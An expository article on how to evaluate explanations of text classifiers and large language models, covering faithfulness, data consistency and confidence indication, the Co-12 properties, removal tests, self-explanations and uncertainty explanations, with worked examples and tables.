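The first explanation gives every text the same scores for both classes, with 0.5 for the first word, 0.4 for the second and so on. The second draws every score at random. The third is the explanation from the discussion of confidence indication, whose score for the first word encodes the model's confidence and whose other scores are all zero. The fourth is a rationale that selects the entire text. To keep the arithmetic simple, all the texts have the same length and there are two classes.

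| Explanation | Faithfulness | Data consistency | Confidence indication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same scores for every text | About random | Perfect under the masking penalty, correlation undefined | Fails |
| Random scores | Random | Fails | Fails |
| Confidence on the first word | About random | Varies with the model, can be fairly good | Perfect |
| Whole text as rationale | Excellent sufficiency and comprehensiveness | Perfect under the masking penalty, correlation undefined | Fails |

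If every text gets the same scores, the removal test masks words from left to right, regardless of what the model used. The masking curve will therefore resemble the random one, unless the important words tend to come early or late. The result for data consistency depends on the version of the measure. The penalty used in training masks a few words and adds up the changes in the scores. No scores change here, so the penalty is zero, the best possible value. The correlation uses the saliency distances between pairs of texts, which are all zero, so their ranks tie and have a standard deviation of zero. Spearman's correlation divides the covariance of two lists of ranks by the product of their standard deviations, so the result here is 0/0. Confidence indication fails because the two classes have identical scores, so the saliency distance is zero for every text and the regression can only predict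 one value.

Random scores set the baseline for faithfulness. Their correlation with the activation distances is close to zero, since the distance between two random lists does not depend on the model. The masking penalty is large if the scores are redrawn after masking. Two random numbers between 0 and 1 differ by a third on average, so a text with nine sentences would have a penalty of about 3. The saliency distance is also noise, so the regression fits best when it gives that distance no weight.

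Suppose an explanation sets the first word's score to the model's confidence and every other score to zero. The removal test then masks the first word first and the rest in arbitrary order, so the resulting curve is close to that of a random ordering, while the regression can recover the confidence exactly. Data consistency is harder to predict. The saliency distance between two texts depends only on the difference between the probabilities the model gives their correct labels. If the model gives similar probabilities to texts it processes similarly, the correlation used to measure data consistency will be positive, even though the scores contain no information about individual words.

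If the rationale is the whole text, its sufficiency is m(x) − m(x) = 0. Its comprehensiveness is the drop in probability from the full text to an empty one. If the probability falls from 0.95 to 0.50, the score is 0.45, which is probably about as high as any rationale could get. If every sentence has a score of 1, masking a few words doesn't change the scores, and the correlation is undefined for the same reason as before. The regression from the 2022 training paper receives a maximum, minimum and mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0 for every text, so it can't use these values to distinguish confident predictions from uncertain ones.

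The same paper's simpler test of confidence indication doesn't detect this failure. It measures the gap between the model's confidence and the score of the top sentence, which here is 1 − confidence. For a model with an average confidence of 0.95, the average gap is 0.05, the same as the FEVER model's after training.

Faithfulness guarantees neither data consistency nor confidence indication. If we multiply all of an explanation's scores for each text by a random positive number, the ranking of the words stays the same, so a good masking curve stays good. But the sizes of the scores become mostly noise, which ruins both the correlation and confidence indication. In the explanation that encodes confidence in the first word's score, moving that score to a randomly chosen word leaves the total unchanged, so confidence indication is still perfect. But if a score of 0.45 is on the second word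 before masking and on the fifth word afterwards, the masking penalty is 0.9 instead of zero.

### The best method depends on the property

Real explanation methods show the same separation, though less starkly. This table ranks five of the methods that Atanasova and colleagues tested with BERT on e-SNLI, and a rank of 1 is best. The three gradient methods use the L2 norm, and confidence indication was measured after up-sampling.

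| Method | Faithfulness | Data consistency | Confidence indication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value sampling | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Occlusion | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| InputXGradient | 1 | 2 | 3= |
| Guided Backpropagation | 2= | 1 | 3= |
| Saliency | 2= | 5 | 5 |

Shapley value sampling ranks first on confidence indication and last on faithfulness. The rank correlation between the two properties is −0.76, but five methods are too few to draw much from this correlation, especially since three of them are variations on the same gradient.

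Two of the ranks are also doubtful, because the published figures for Shapley value sampling's faithfulness and Saliency's data consistency are probably wrong. If Saliency's correct data consistency figure matches Guided Backpropagation's, Saliency shares first place and Shapley value sampling drops to fourth.

The contrast between faithfulness and confidence indication doesn't depend on either figure. Across all nine combinations of network and dataset, Shapley value sampling ranks first of these five on confidence indication and fourth or fifth on faithfulness. This fits how the two properties are measured, since confidence indication depends on the total of the scores, while the masking curve used for faithfulness depends only on their order.

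### What happens when the properties are averaged

Atanasova and colleagues average all five rescaled properties and conclude that gradient methods are the best for all three networks and all three tasks. A gradient method has the highest average in seven of the nine settings, and LIME has the highest in the other two.

One of the exceptions is BERT on e-SNLI, where LIME averages 0.809 and the best gradient method, InputXGradient with the L2 norm, averages 0.796. The average includes agreement with human rationales, on which LIME does worse (0.465 against 0.624), so LIME's lead would be larger for someone who has no human rationales and must leave that property out.

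The average also hides failures. For BERT on the film reviews, random saliency scores 0.517, higher than four of the nine real variants, including Shapley value sampling (0.481) and Occlusion (0.323). Shapley value sampling is the best method for confidence indication in that setting, but a developer who chose it for that reason would see from the average only that it is worse than random.

For BERT, LIME has the highest rationale consistency on e-SNLI and the highest data consistency on the tweets. These results don't support the claim in the study's summary that Shapley value sampling, LIME and Occlusion do worse than gradients on every property except confidence indication.

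Rescaling causes another problem. The study doesn't specify its formula, but a common one, (value − worst)/(best − worst), makes each method's score depend on the other methods in the comparison. In this invented example, higher values are better on both properties.

| Method | Property 1 | Property 2 | Average when comparing A, B and C | Average after adding D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
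| B | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.38 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.1 | – | 0 |

A ranks above B until D is added to the comparison. D scores very poorly on property 1, which makes the difference between A and B on that property look small, so B now ranks above A although neither has changed.

### Why agreement with people cannot replace faithfulness

Atanasova and colleagues measure human agreement with average precision. They go through the words from most to least salient and, at each word that people marked, calculate what share of the words so far are marked. If people marked two words and the explanation ranks them first and third, the average precision is (1/1 + 2/3)/2 = 0.83. They average this over all texts.

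On e-SNLI with InputXGradient and the L2 norm, BERT's explanations match human judgement more closely than the CNN's do (0.624 against 0.580). But the CNN's explanations have a lower, and therefore better, area under the masking curve (31.55 against 37.05).

Part of that gap comes from the CNN's lower F1 before masking (0.768 against 0.892 for BERT). If we divide each network's area by the area it would have if masking did not lower its F1, the results are almost equal, at 0.41 for the CNN and 0.42 for BERT. The comparison is therefore only weak evidence that the CNN's explanations are more faithful, and it provides no evidence that BERT's higher agreement with people made its explanations more faithful.

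Comparing methods on a single network avoids the problem of different starting points. For BERT on the film reviews, Saliency with the L2 norm has an average precision of 0.188, compared with 0.079 for random scores, but it does no better than random on faithfulness.

Even for an untrained LSTM on e-SNLI, the study's Saliency with the mean has an average precision of 0.411, well above the 0.297 of random scores. This is also higher than Shapley value sampling (0.396) and Occlusion (0.358) on the trained LSTM. The paper doesn't discuss why. Word position might be responsible, if the network's structure gives larger gradients to positions where people also tend to mark words.

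Task performance does not reliably predict agreement with people either. The study reports that the CNN and LSTM always agree less with people than BERT does, but on the tweets the CNN's agreement score is 0.816 and BERT's is 0.774, even though BERT is the better classifier.

Low agreement is just as hard to interpret. In *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) use an example from the work on LIME, in which a classifier tells huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. As with the name "Streep", highlighting the snow would correctly explain the model but agree poorly with human judgement. We can't tell from low agreement alone whether the model or the explanation is at fault.

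Human rationales become more useful once an explanation has passed a removal test. If a faithful explanation highlights different words from the ones people marked, the developer has probably found either a shortcut in the model or evidence that the annotators missed, and the faithfulness score would show neither. Atanasova and colleagues assume that users find explanations easier to understand when they match human rationales. This is plausible, but their study did not test it on users. Human rationales can also be used to train a model to select evidence. Training with the three properties instead worked poorly on two of three datasets.

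### The Co-12 properties

Nauta and colleagues reviewed 361 papers from twelve major conferences between 2014 and 2020, and sorted the evaluation methods under twelve properties, a wider set than the three discussed here. Of the 312 papers that introduced an explanation method, 33 per cent offered only examples as evidence that it worked.

The five properties of the 2020 diagnostic study correspond roughly to these entries.

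| 2020 study | Co-12 property | Meaning in Co-12 |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Correctness | The explanation is true to the model |
| Data consistency | Continuity | Similar inputs have similar explanations |
| Rationale consistency | Consistency | Identical inputs have identical explanations, including across equivalent models |
| Confidence indication | Confidence | The explanation contains accurate information about certainty |
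| Human agreement | Coherence | The explanation fits prior knowledge and beliefs |

Despite its name, data consistency belongs under continuity rather than consistency, though the definitions of data consistency and continuity differ. Continuity concerns small changes to an input that leave the model's response nearly the same, so it doesn't cover similar outputs that come from different processing.

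Faithfulness also has two parts, which Nauta and colleagues call correctness and completeness. Completeness is how much of the model's behaviour the explanation covers. An image explanation that shows only one relevant pixel may be correct but is probably incomplete. Showing the entire image makes the explanation complete, but its scores for individual pixels are probably wrong. The whole-text rationale is likewise complete but probably not correct.

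Researchers differ on which tests measure correctness and which measure completeness. Nauta and colleagues count both keeping only the explanation and removing it as tests of completeness, and treat step-by-step removal mainly as a test of correctness. Pastor, in *Evaluation of Explanations*, a set of course slides based on Nauta and colleagues' survey, matches comprehensiveness with correctness and sufficiency with completeness.

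Confidence in Co-12 can mean either the model's certainty about its prediction or the likelihood that the explanation is right. Confidence indication covers only the first. Just two of the 361 papers evaluated the confidence information in their explanations. The property still gets little attention. *EXCODER* (2026), a study of explanations for time series classifiers, adopts the Co-12 framework and lists correctness, completeness, consistency, continuity and coherence among the properties it tests, but does not list confidence.

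Some of the remaining properties catch the poor explanations above. Compactness, the size of the explanation, would rule out the whole-text rationale. The survey also lists a test of correctness that replaces the model's weights with random ones and checks whether the explanation changes. The explanation with the same scores for every text would fail because its scores never change, but random scores would pass if they were redrawn each time. Nauta and colleagues therefore treat passing this test as necessary but not sufficient for correctness.

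### Choosing a property for the task

The importance of each property depends on how the explanation will be used. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, asked 35 experts on explainable AI and 32 crowd workers with investing experience to rate twelve criteria from 1 (not important) to 5 (very important) for different uses. Three of the criteria are close to the properties discussed here, including stability (the explanation stays consistent for similar cases) and uncertainty (the explanation reflects how certain the AI is).

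| Use | Faithfulness | Stability | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improving a model (experts only) | 4.61 | 4.27 | 4.24 |
| Auditing a model | 4.66 | 3.97 | 4.06 |
| Supporting a decision | 4.22 | 3.88 | 4.31 |

These are opinions from a small sample, and some of the differences are too small to rely on. For decisions, uncertainty is only 0.09 points ahead of faithfulness, and Liao and colleagues place both in the top group of criteria. For auditing, faithfulness is the only criterion in the top group.

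For debugging, faithfulness should come first. A developer who concludes from an explanation that a film review classifier relies on "Streep" might add negative reviews of her films to the training data, which would be wasted effort if the explanation was wrong. Data consistency then helps the developer judge whether the problem extends to similar reviews. But Liao and colleagues point out that stability can conflict with faithfulness when the model's own decisions are unstable. A developer looking for such instability should therefore prefer the correlation with activations to the masking penalty.

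An auditor has to find out whether a model used something it shouldn't have, such as an applicant's postcode in a loan decision. Comprehensiveness suits this better than sufficiency, because a rationale without the postcode can be sufficient even if the postcode also influenced the model. Redundant evidence can still hide that influence, so the auditor should also remove the postcode directly, alone and together with related information. Participants in the survey likewise rated completeness higher for auditing (4.28) than for any other use. An audit should specify which faithfulness measure it used, since these measures can contradict one another.

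Confidence indication matters most to someone deciding whether to trust a single prediction, because they need to know how sure the model is. Liao and colleagues knew of no established method for measuring whether explanations communicate uncertainty, and suggested comparing the degree of uncertainty an explanation signals with the true uncertainty. The 2020 measure already did something similar. However, a calibrated probability displayed next to the prediction would convey the confidence more directly. An explanation can also show what the confidence is based on, but only if it is faithful.

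To apply their ratings, Liao and colleagues suggest using them as weights and adding up a method's scores on the different criteria. But the ratings are so close together that the weights have little effect. Suppose Method A scores 0.1 on faithfulness, 0.5 on data consistency and 0.9 on confidence indication, while Method B scores 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. With the weights for auditing, A's average is

(4.66 × 0.1 + 3.97 × 0.5 + 4.06 × 0.9) / (4.66 + 3.97 + 4.06) = 0.48,

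and B's is 0.52. An auditor who saw only these averages might think the methods were almost equally suitable, even though A's explanations hardly reflect the model.

Separate scores would rule A out at once. Nauta and colleagues also recommend reporting the properties side by side, for example in a radar chart, so that people can make an informed trade-off. Each score should come with the result for random saliency on the same model and data. If a method fails to beat random saliency on faithfulness, high scores on the other two properties should not compensate.

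## Applying the properties to large language models

The measures described so far assume a classifier that picks a label from a short list. A large language model writes its answer token by token, so there is no fixed set of classes to compare. Many leading models are also closed, so outsiders can read their replies but not their activations, and often not their token probabilities. A language model can also write an explanation of its own answer, called a self-explanation, which may use words that aren't in the input.

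Removal tests need only small changes to work on generated text. Data consistency needs a different measure for closed models, and confidence indication has no accepted substitute measure for free-text answers.

### Removal tests for generated text

A language model chooses each token from its vocabulary, given the prompt and everything it has written so far. Each choice is a classification, so saliency methods for classifiers can score how much each earlier word influenced it. The usual way to explain a longer output is to add up each prompt word's scores across all the output tokens. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, object that this ignores the text the model wrote before its answer. If the model solves a problem in steps, its last sentence may depend mostly on an earlier step, and the part of the prompt that led to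 that step gets too low a score.

Their method, CAGE, sets negative scores to zero and rescales the rest so that the scores behind each generated token add up to 1. It then passes the credit for earlier steps back to the prompt. Suppose a model writes one intermediate step and then an answer. The step's scores are 0.8 for prompt sentence A and 0.2 for sentence B. The answer's scores are 0.1 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.6 for the step. The usual method keeps only the 0.1 and 0.3, so B looks more important. CAGE gives A 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.58 and B 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.42, which reverses the order. For longer outputs, if A is the matrix of direct scores, the total scores are

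A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)⁻¹,

where each power adds the paths that are one step longer.

To test the scores, Walker and Ewetz replaced the prompt's sentences with end-of-sequence tokens, starting with the highest-scoring sentence, and recorded the probability of the original output after each replacement. This gives a masking curve that uses this probability instead of F1, so it needs no correct labels. They used Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen 3 models with 4 and 8 billion. In one dataset, Facts, the model is asked to repeat three of nine claims. Math consists of word problems with irrelevant sentences inserted, and MorehopQA has questions that require several steps of reasoning over a long text.

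The table shows the areas for the larger Llama model (lower is better).

| Underlying method | Math: direct scores | Math: CAGE | MorehopQA: direct scores | MorehopQA: CAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.429 | 0.412 | 0.474 | 0.412 |
| Attention × Integrated Gradients | 0.429 | 0.409 | 0.470 | 0.418 |
| Context length probing | 0.238 | 0.222 | 0.332 | 0.320 |
| ReAGent | 0.277 | 0.218 | 0.358 | 0.319 |
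| Sentence removal | 0.285 | 0.221 | 0.341 | 0.307 |

CAGE lowered the area in all 80 comparisons in the main results, which cover two versions of the test. The average improvement was 11 per cent on MorehopQA and Facts and 16 per cent on Math, with maximums of 30 and 37 per cent. Some improvements were tiny, such as a drop from 0.185 to 0.184.

The choice of underlying method can matter more than adding CAGE. On Math, replacing Integrated Gradients with context length probing lowers the area from 0.429 to 0.238, while adding CAGE to Integrated Gradients lowers it only to 0.412. Context length probing and sentence removal both insert the same end-of-sequence tokens as the test, which may help them. But ReAGent inserts another model's predictions, and with CAGE it does just as well. The results include no random ranking, so they don't show how far any method improves on chance.

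The 40 per cent average gain in the abstract comes from a different measure, of how evenly the scores cover the original sentences of a maths problem. This measure assumes that the model needed every sentence, so it is closer to measuring agreement with people than faithfulness.

Removal tests on generated text can mislead because the probability of the exact text can fall when the model becomes more likely to word the same answer differently. Even an explanation that does well on these tests may not contain what users want to know. Sun (2026), in the doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, reports that highlighted tokens can be highly faithful and still be a poor guide to whether a language model used the documents supplied with a question.

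### Rationales that the model names itself

When users can only exchange text with a model, they can ask it which words mattered and check its answer. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (Madsen, Chandar and Reddy, 2024) proposed the following test.

1. Ask the model to classify a text, allowing "unknown" as an answer.
2. Ask it to list the most important words, without which it could not determine the label.
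3. Replace those words with a redaction marker.
4. Ask the model to classify the redacted text in a new conversation, so that the earlier exchange can't influence it.

The rationale passes if the model now answers "unknown". Madsen, Chandar and Reddy also had models redact the text themselves, and asked them for edits that would reverse their answers. They tested Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral models from 2023, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and found no kind of explanation reliable throughout. On film reviews, the most faithful explanations were the edits for Llama 2, the word lists for Mistral and the redactions for the larger Falcon model. The largest Llama 2 model's word lists worked on only two of four datasets.

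This test turns comprehensiveness into a yes-or-no question, and a model could pass it by redacting the entire text. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy acknowledge this but did not see models do it. A model that answers "unknown" whenever the text contains a redaction marker would also pass, regardless of which words it had named, so the test needs random redactions for comparison. A model that tends to guess instead of answering "unknown" would fail even if its rationale were correct.

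*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.87 between model size and how often a model's edit changes its own prediction. Larger models' edits also agreed more with human rationales. Larger models may do better on both measures because they understand the task better. Anyone who understands film reviews can change "superb" to "awful" and expect a competent classifier to change its answer, without knowing how the classifier reached its original answer. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy would still call such an explanation faithful, because it correctly predicts the model's behaviour.

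*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper, argues that removal tests are unsuitable for self-explanations because asking for an explanation can change the answer, and so can small changes in wording. A new answer after redaction may therefore not be due to the missing words. Using harmless rewording as a control would help. If redaction changes 40 of 100 answers and harmless rewording changes 15, the missing words probably account for only about 25.

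### Free-text explanations

A free-text explanation often contains words that are not in the input, so one can't test it by removing those words from the input. In *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023) instead insert a word or short phrase into the input and look for cases where the prediction changes. If the explanation for the new prediction doesn't mention the inserted text, they count it as unfaithful.

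For example, a model labelled the hypothesis "A tall person in a suit" as neutral with respect to a premise about a musician in a black suit. After the researchers inserted "blue" before "suit", the label changed to contradiction. The model's explanation was "A man is not a tall person", which doesn't mention the colour.

The researchers applied the test to four versions of T5-base, a small language model, that they had trained to give labels and explanations. They tried insertions proposed by a second T5 model as well as random adjectives and adverbs. For each dataset, the table gives the results for the version with the most unfaithful explanations.

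| Dataset | Texts where an insertion changed the prediction | Of these, explanation omits it | Share of all texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 67.3% | 55.0% | 37.0% |
| CoS-E (commonsense questions) | 67.5% | 87.5% | 59.0% |
| ComVE (spotting the absurd sentence) | 61.8% | 84.0% | 51.9% |

The last column is the product of the other two, so a model whose predictions rarely change looks more faithful even if its explanations are no better. The figures also depend on how many insertions the researchers try. Atanasova and colleagues therefore warn against reading the figures as overall rates of unfaithfulness.

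An explanation that repeats the whole input would always pass the test, because it mentions the insertion. Phi-CCT, the correlation that Cheah's training reward approximates, avoids this by also counting mentions of insertions that changed nothing. Checking for mentions can also fail because an explanation may paraphrase the inserted word. Atanasova and colleagues read 800 explanations and found no paraphrases, but newer models write more freely. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) still uses exact string matching to apply the test to large language models.

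The 2023 paper also proposes a counterpart to sufficiency, which builds a new input from the reasons in the explanation. One model labelled a pair of sentences neutral and explained, "Just because people are talking does not mean they are having a chat." When given only "People are talking" and "They are having a chat", it switched to entailment, so the stated reason did not support the original label. The researchers could rebuild only 39 to 45 per cent of the e-SNLI inputs, because the method needs explanations that follow a known template. The prediction changed for 17 to 24 per cent of the rebuilt inputs.

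Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, question whether tests of this kind measure faithfulness. The tests compare a model's outputs with each other, so they can show that the model contradicts itself, but not that the same computation produced the answer and the explanation. Failing a test is therefore stronger evidence of unfaithfulness than passing is of faithfulness.

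#### Can the explanation help predict the model?

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, propose that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs. This criterion applies to any explanation one can put into words, so researchers can use it to compare saliency scores with self-explanations.

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) made such a comparison with 1,204 pairs of questions. Both questions in a pair were about the same Wikipedia passage. A judge model, GPT-5-mini, received a model's answer to one question and predicted that model's answer to the other, with and without an explanation of the first answer. The table shows how many percentage points each explanation added to the share of exactly correct predictions.

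| Explanation | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring sentence, in a fixed template | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Highest-scoring token, in a fixed template | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |
| Highest-scoring evidence, rewritten by GPT-4o-mini | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Model's own explanation after answering | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Model's step-by-step reasoning before answering | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |

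The sentence with the highest saliency score helped the judge much more than the explanation the model gave afterwards. Rewriting the evidence to make it fluent removed most of the benefit, perhaps because the rewrite left out details.

Step-by-step reasoning (chain-of-thought) helped most, but much of that help was not specific to the model. Llama's reasoning added 24.0 points to predictions of Llama's answers and an average of 18.2 points to predictions of the other models' answers. About three quarters of the benefit therefore came from information about the passage and the task. Sun found that training a model to do better on one test of chain-of-thought faithfulness did not consistently improve its results on others.

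*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found that self-explanations helped both people and judge models predict a model's behavior, but how much they helped depended on how the researchers constructed the follow-up questions.

### What vision-language models say about their inputs

Removal tests are simple for models that take both text and images, because an entire input can be left out. In *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026) gave each model only one of two inputs and asked for an answer. They also asked whether that input was enough and what the model would answer if it had the other one. They then supplied both inputs and compared the new answer with the model's prediction.

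They tested ten models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on four tasks with each of the two inputs missing in turn, for a total of 80 settings. The answer changed more often than the model had predicted in 78 settings and never changed in the other two. The table gives medians.

| Task | Model predicts a change | Answer changes |
|---|---|---|
| Film genres from plot and poster | 9.6% | 70.1% |
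| Odd or even function, as formula or graph | 0.0% | 7.4% |
| Maximum flow through a network, as text or picture | 0.0% | 34.4% |
| Driving questions from two sets of cameras | 1.8% | 28.7% |

On the film task, a model's warning that its input was insufficient was usually correct, as the missing input changed the answer in a median of 77.6 per cent of such cases. But a median of only 13.9 per cent of the answers that changed had come with this warning.

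Part of the gap comes from the set-up. The prompt included a hint that repeating the current answer was normal if the missing input would add nothing. Without this hint, two of the models predicted changes on the film task more often, with the median rising from 10.3 to 32.0 per cent. It is also strict to count any difference in a list of genres as a change, although a looser rule still gave 62.9 per cent. Asking for the self-report can change an answer, so Javadov and colleagues repeated the comparison with the same prompt template on both sides. The film figure was then 60.6 or 71.0 per cent, depending on the template, so the gap remained large.

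When given both inputs, the models also overstated how often one alone would be enough. On the film task, neither input alone reproduced the joint answer in 38.0 per cent of cases, but the models' statements implied this in only 14.3 per cent. On the driving task, annotators had marked which camera showed the evidence, so plausibility could be compared with faithfulness. The models' statements described the location of the evidence more accurately than they described the models' behaviour. When the statements singled out one set of cameras, it was the annotated set 97.3 per cent of the time, compared with 86.9 per cent when the researchers inferred the set from the models' behaviour.

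### Data consistency without activations

The original measure of data consistency correlates the distance between explanations with the distance between activations. With an open model, researchers can record activations, but they must decide which tokens to compare when two outputs differ in length and wording. With a closed model, they can't compute the measure.

In practice, one can instead paraphrase an input, check that the answer stays the same and compare the explanations. Sampling complicates this, because a language model may explain the same input differently each time. Suppose a model names five important words per review. If its lists differ by one word on average between two runs on the same review, and by two between a review and its paraphrase, half of the apparent inconsistency is sampling noise. Always choosing the most probable token reduces the noise but may not remove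 it. Javadov and colleagues note that their software's outputs were not exactly reproducible even then.

*Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) applies the paraphrase test to saliency scores. With its own attribution method, the rankings before and after paraphrasing had a Spearman correlation of 0.69, and the five top-ranked items overlapped by 86 per cent, so the top of the ranking was fairly stable even though the rest changed. *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition* (2026) found that explanations for BERT-type classifiers became less stable after paraphrasing, even when the label stayed the same.

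For self-explanations, one can vary the request for an explanation as well as the input. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) does this for models that decide whether two records describe the same thing. It compares how a model ranks the records' attributes, because the absolute scores are more likely to change between prompts. The comparison uses Kendall's tau, the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. If two rankings of four attributes disagree about one of the six pairs, tau is 5/6 − 1/6 = 0.67.

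*LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) changes the framing while keeping what it calls the functional state fixed. Four models reported how aversive their situation was before and after using a tool that left this state unchanged. The reported level fell for all four, for example from 4.00 to 2.55 for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 2.08 to 1.72 for GPT-5.1. Because the models were reporting a supposed internal state rather than giving reasons for an answer, these results are only indirect evidence about explanations of predictions.

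Paraphrase tests replace only half of the original measure. Like the masking penalty, they give a perfect score to a model that explains every review the same way, unless researchers also compare unrelated inputs. Even then, they can't show whether the model processed two inputs differently while giving the same answer, as with the classifier that relies on Streep's name but not on Blanchett's. For closed models, there is no accepted substitute for that part of the measure.

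### Confidence indication without fixed classes

For generated text, the nearest equivalent of a classifier's confidence is the probability of the answer's tokens, but this depends on the wording. If a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.50 and "It is Paris" 0.45, the total probability of that answer is 0.95, although neither wording has a high probability. Multiplying token probabilities also favours shorter answers, so some researchers use the geometric mean instead. For three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, the product is 0.65 and the geometric mean is 0.87.

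A model can state its confidence in words, such as "I am 90 per cent sure", but it generates this statement like any other text, and the stated figure need not match the token probabilities. Researchers can also sample many answers and count how many agree, which works with closed models. *Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) compares repeated sampling, paraphrasing and self-reports as ways to judge how credible an answer is.

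The original confidence indication measure still works for multiple-choice questions if the model's token probabilities are available, because the options can serve as classes. Free text has no other classes whose saliency scores can be subtracted, so the saliency distance can't be computed. Some newer methods also discard information the measure needs. For example, CAGE rescales the scores behind each token to add up to 1, so their total is the same however confident the model was.

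#### Confidence in a citation

In *ViTaB-A*, Alqurnawi, Biswas and colleagues (2026) studied whether a model's confidence indicates that it has cited the right evidence. They gave models a table, a question and its correct answer, and asked which cells supported the answer. They computed token confidence from the probabilities of the cited cells. For stated confidence, they used a second prompt to ask the model how certain it was that the citation was correct, on a six-step scale from 0 to 1.

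Alignment is 1 minus the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between confidence and accuracy. The table shows averages over four models, each with about 4 billion parameters, and three ways of prompting them.

| | Markdown tables | JSON tables | Images of tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation accuracy | 25.6% | 0.9% | 33.9% |
| Token confidence | 73.9% | 56.5% | 71.2% |
| Stated confidence | 65.3% | 49.4% | 81.3% |
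| Alignment of token confidence | 0.555 | 0.601 | 0.600 |
| Alignment of stated confidence | 0.583 | 0.620 | 0.500 |

These alignments are worse than they look. A model that always gave a confidence of 50 per cent would never be off by more than 0.5, so its alignment would be at least 0.75. Alqurnawi and colleagues conclude that confidence does not reliably indicate citation quality, and the models were clearly overconfident on average.

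The measure is less useful for judging whether confidence separates good citations from bad ones. Molmo2 reached an alignment of 0.88 on JSON tables although only 1 per cent of its citations were correct, because its token confidence was also low, averaging 28 per cent. The JSON results may also reflect a problem with numbering the rows, since the models found the right row 71.6 per cent of the time in Markdown but only 5.9 per cent in JSON.

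Confidence indication concerns whether a reader can infer from an explanation how sure the model was of its answer. *ViTaB-A* instead tests whether confidence in the explanation predicts whether the explanation matches the cells people marked. This is calibration applied to citations, and it corresponds to the other meaning of confidence in Co-12, the likelihood that the explanation is right. A model could do well on either test and badly on the other.

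#### Explaining why a model is unsure

The closest relative of confidence indication for language models comes from Sun, whose thesis Isabelle Augenstein and Pepa Atanasova supervised. Sun's method, CLUE, has a fact-checking model explain its uncertainty by pointing to agreements and conflicts between the claim and the evidence. To test these explanations, Sun extended the 2023 insertion test from changes in the predicted label to changes in entropy,

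H = −(sum over all verdicts of p × ln p).

Suppose an inserted word changes the probabilities of three verdicts from 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 to 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. The predicted verdict stays the same, so the original test would ignore the insertion. But the entropy rises from 0.39 to 1.03, so a faithful explanation of the model's uncertainty should mention the inserted word.

This tests whether the explanation identifies the source of the uncertainty, whereas confidence indication tests whether it conveys the amount. The test also needs probabilities for a fixed set of verdicts, so it doesn't solve the problem for closed models or open-ended answers.
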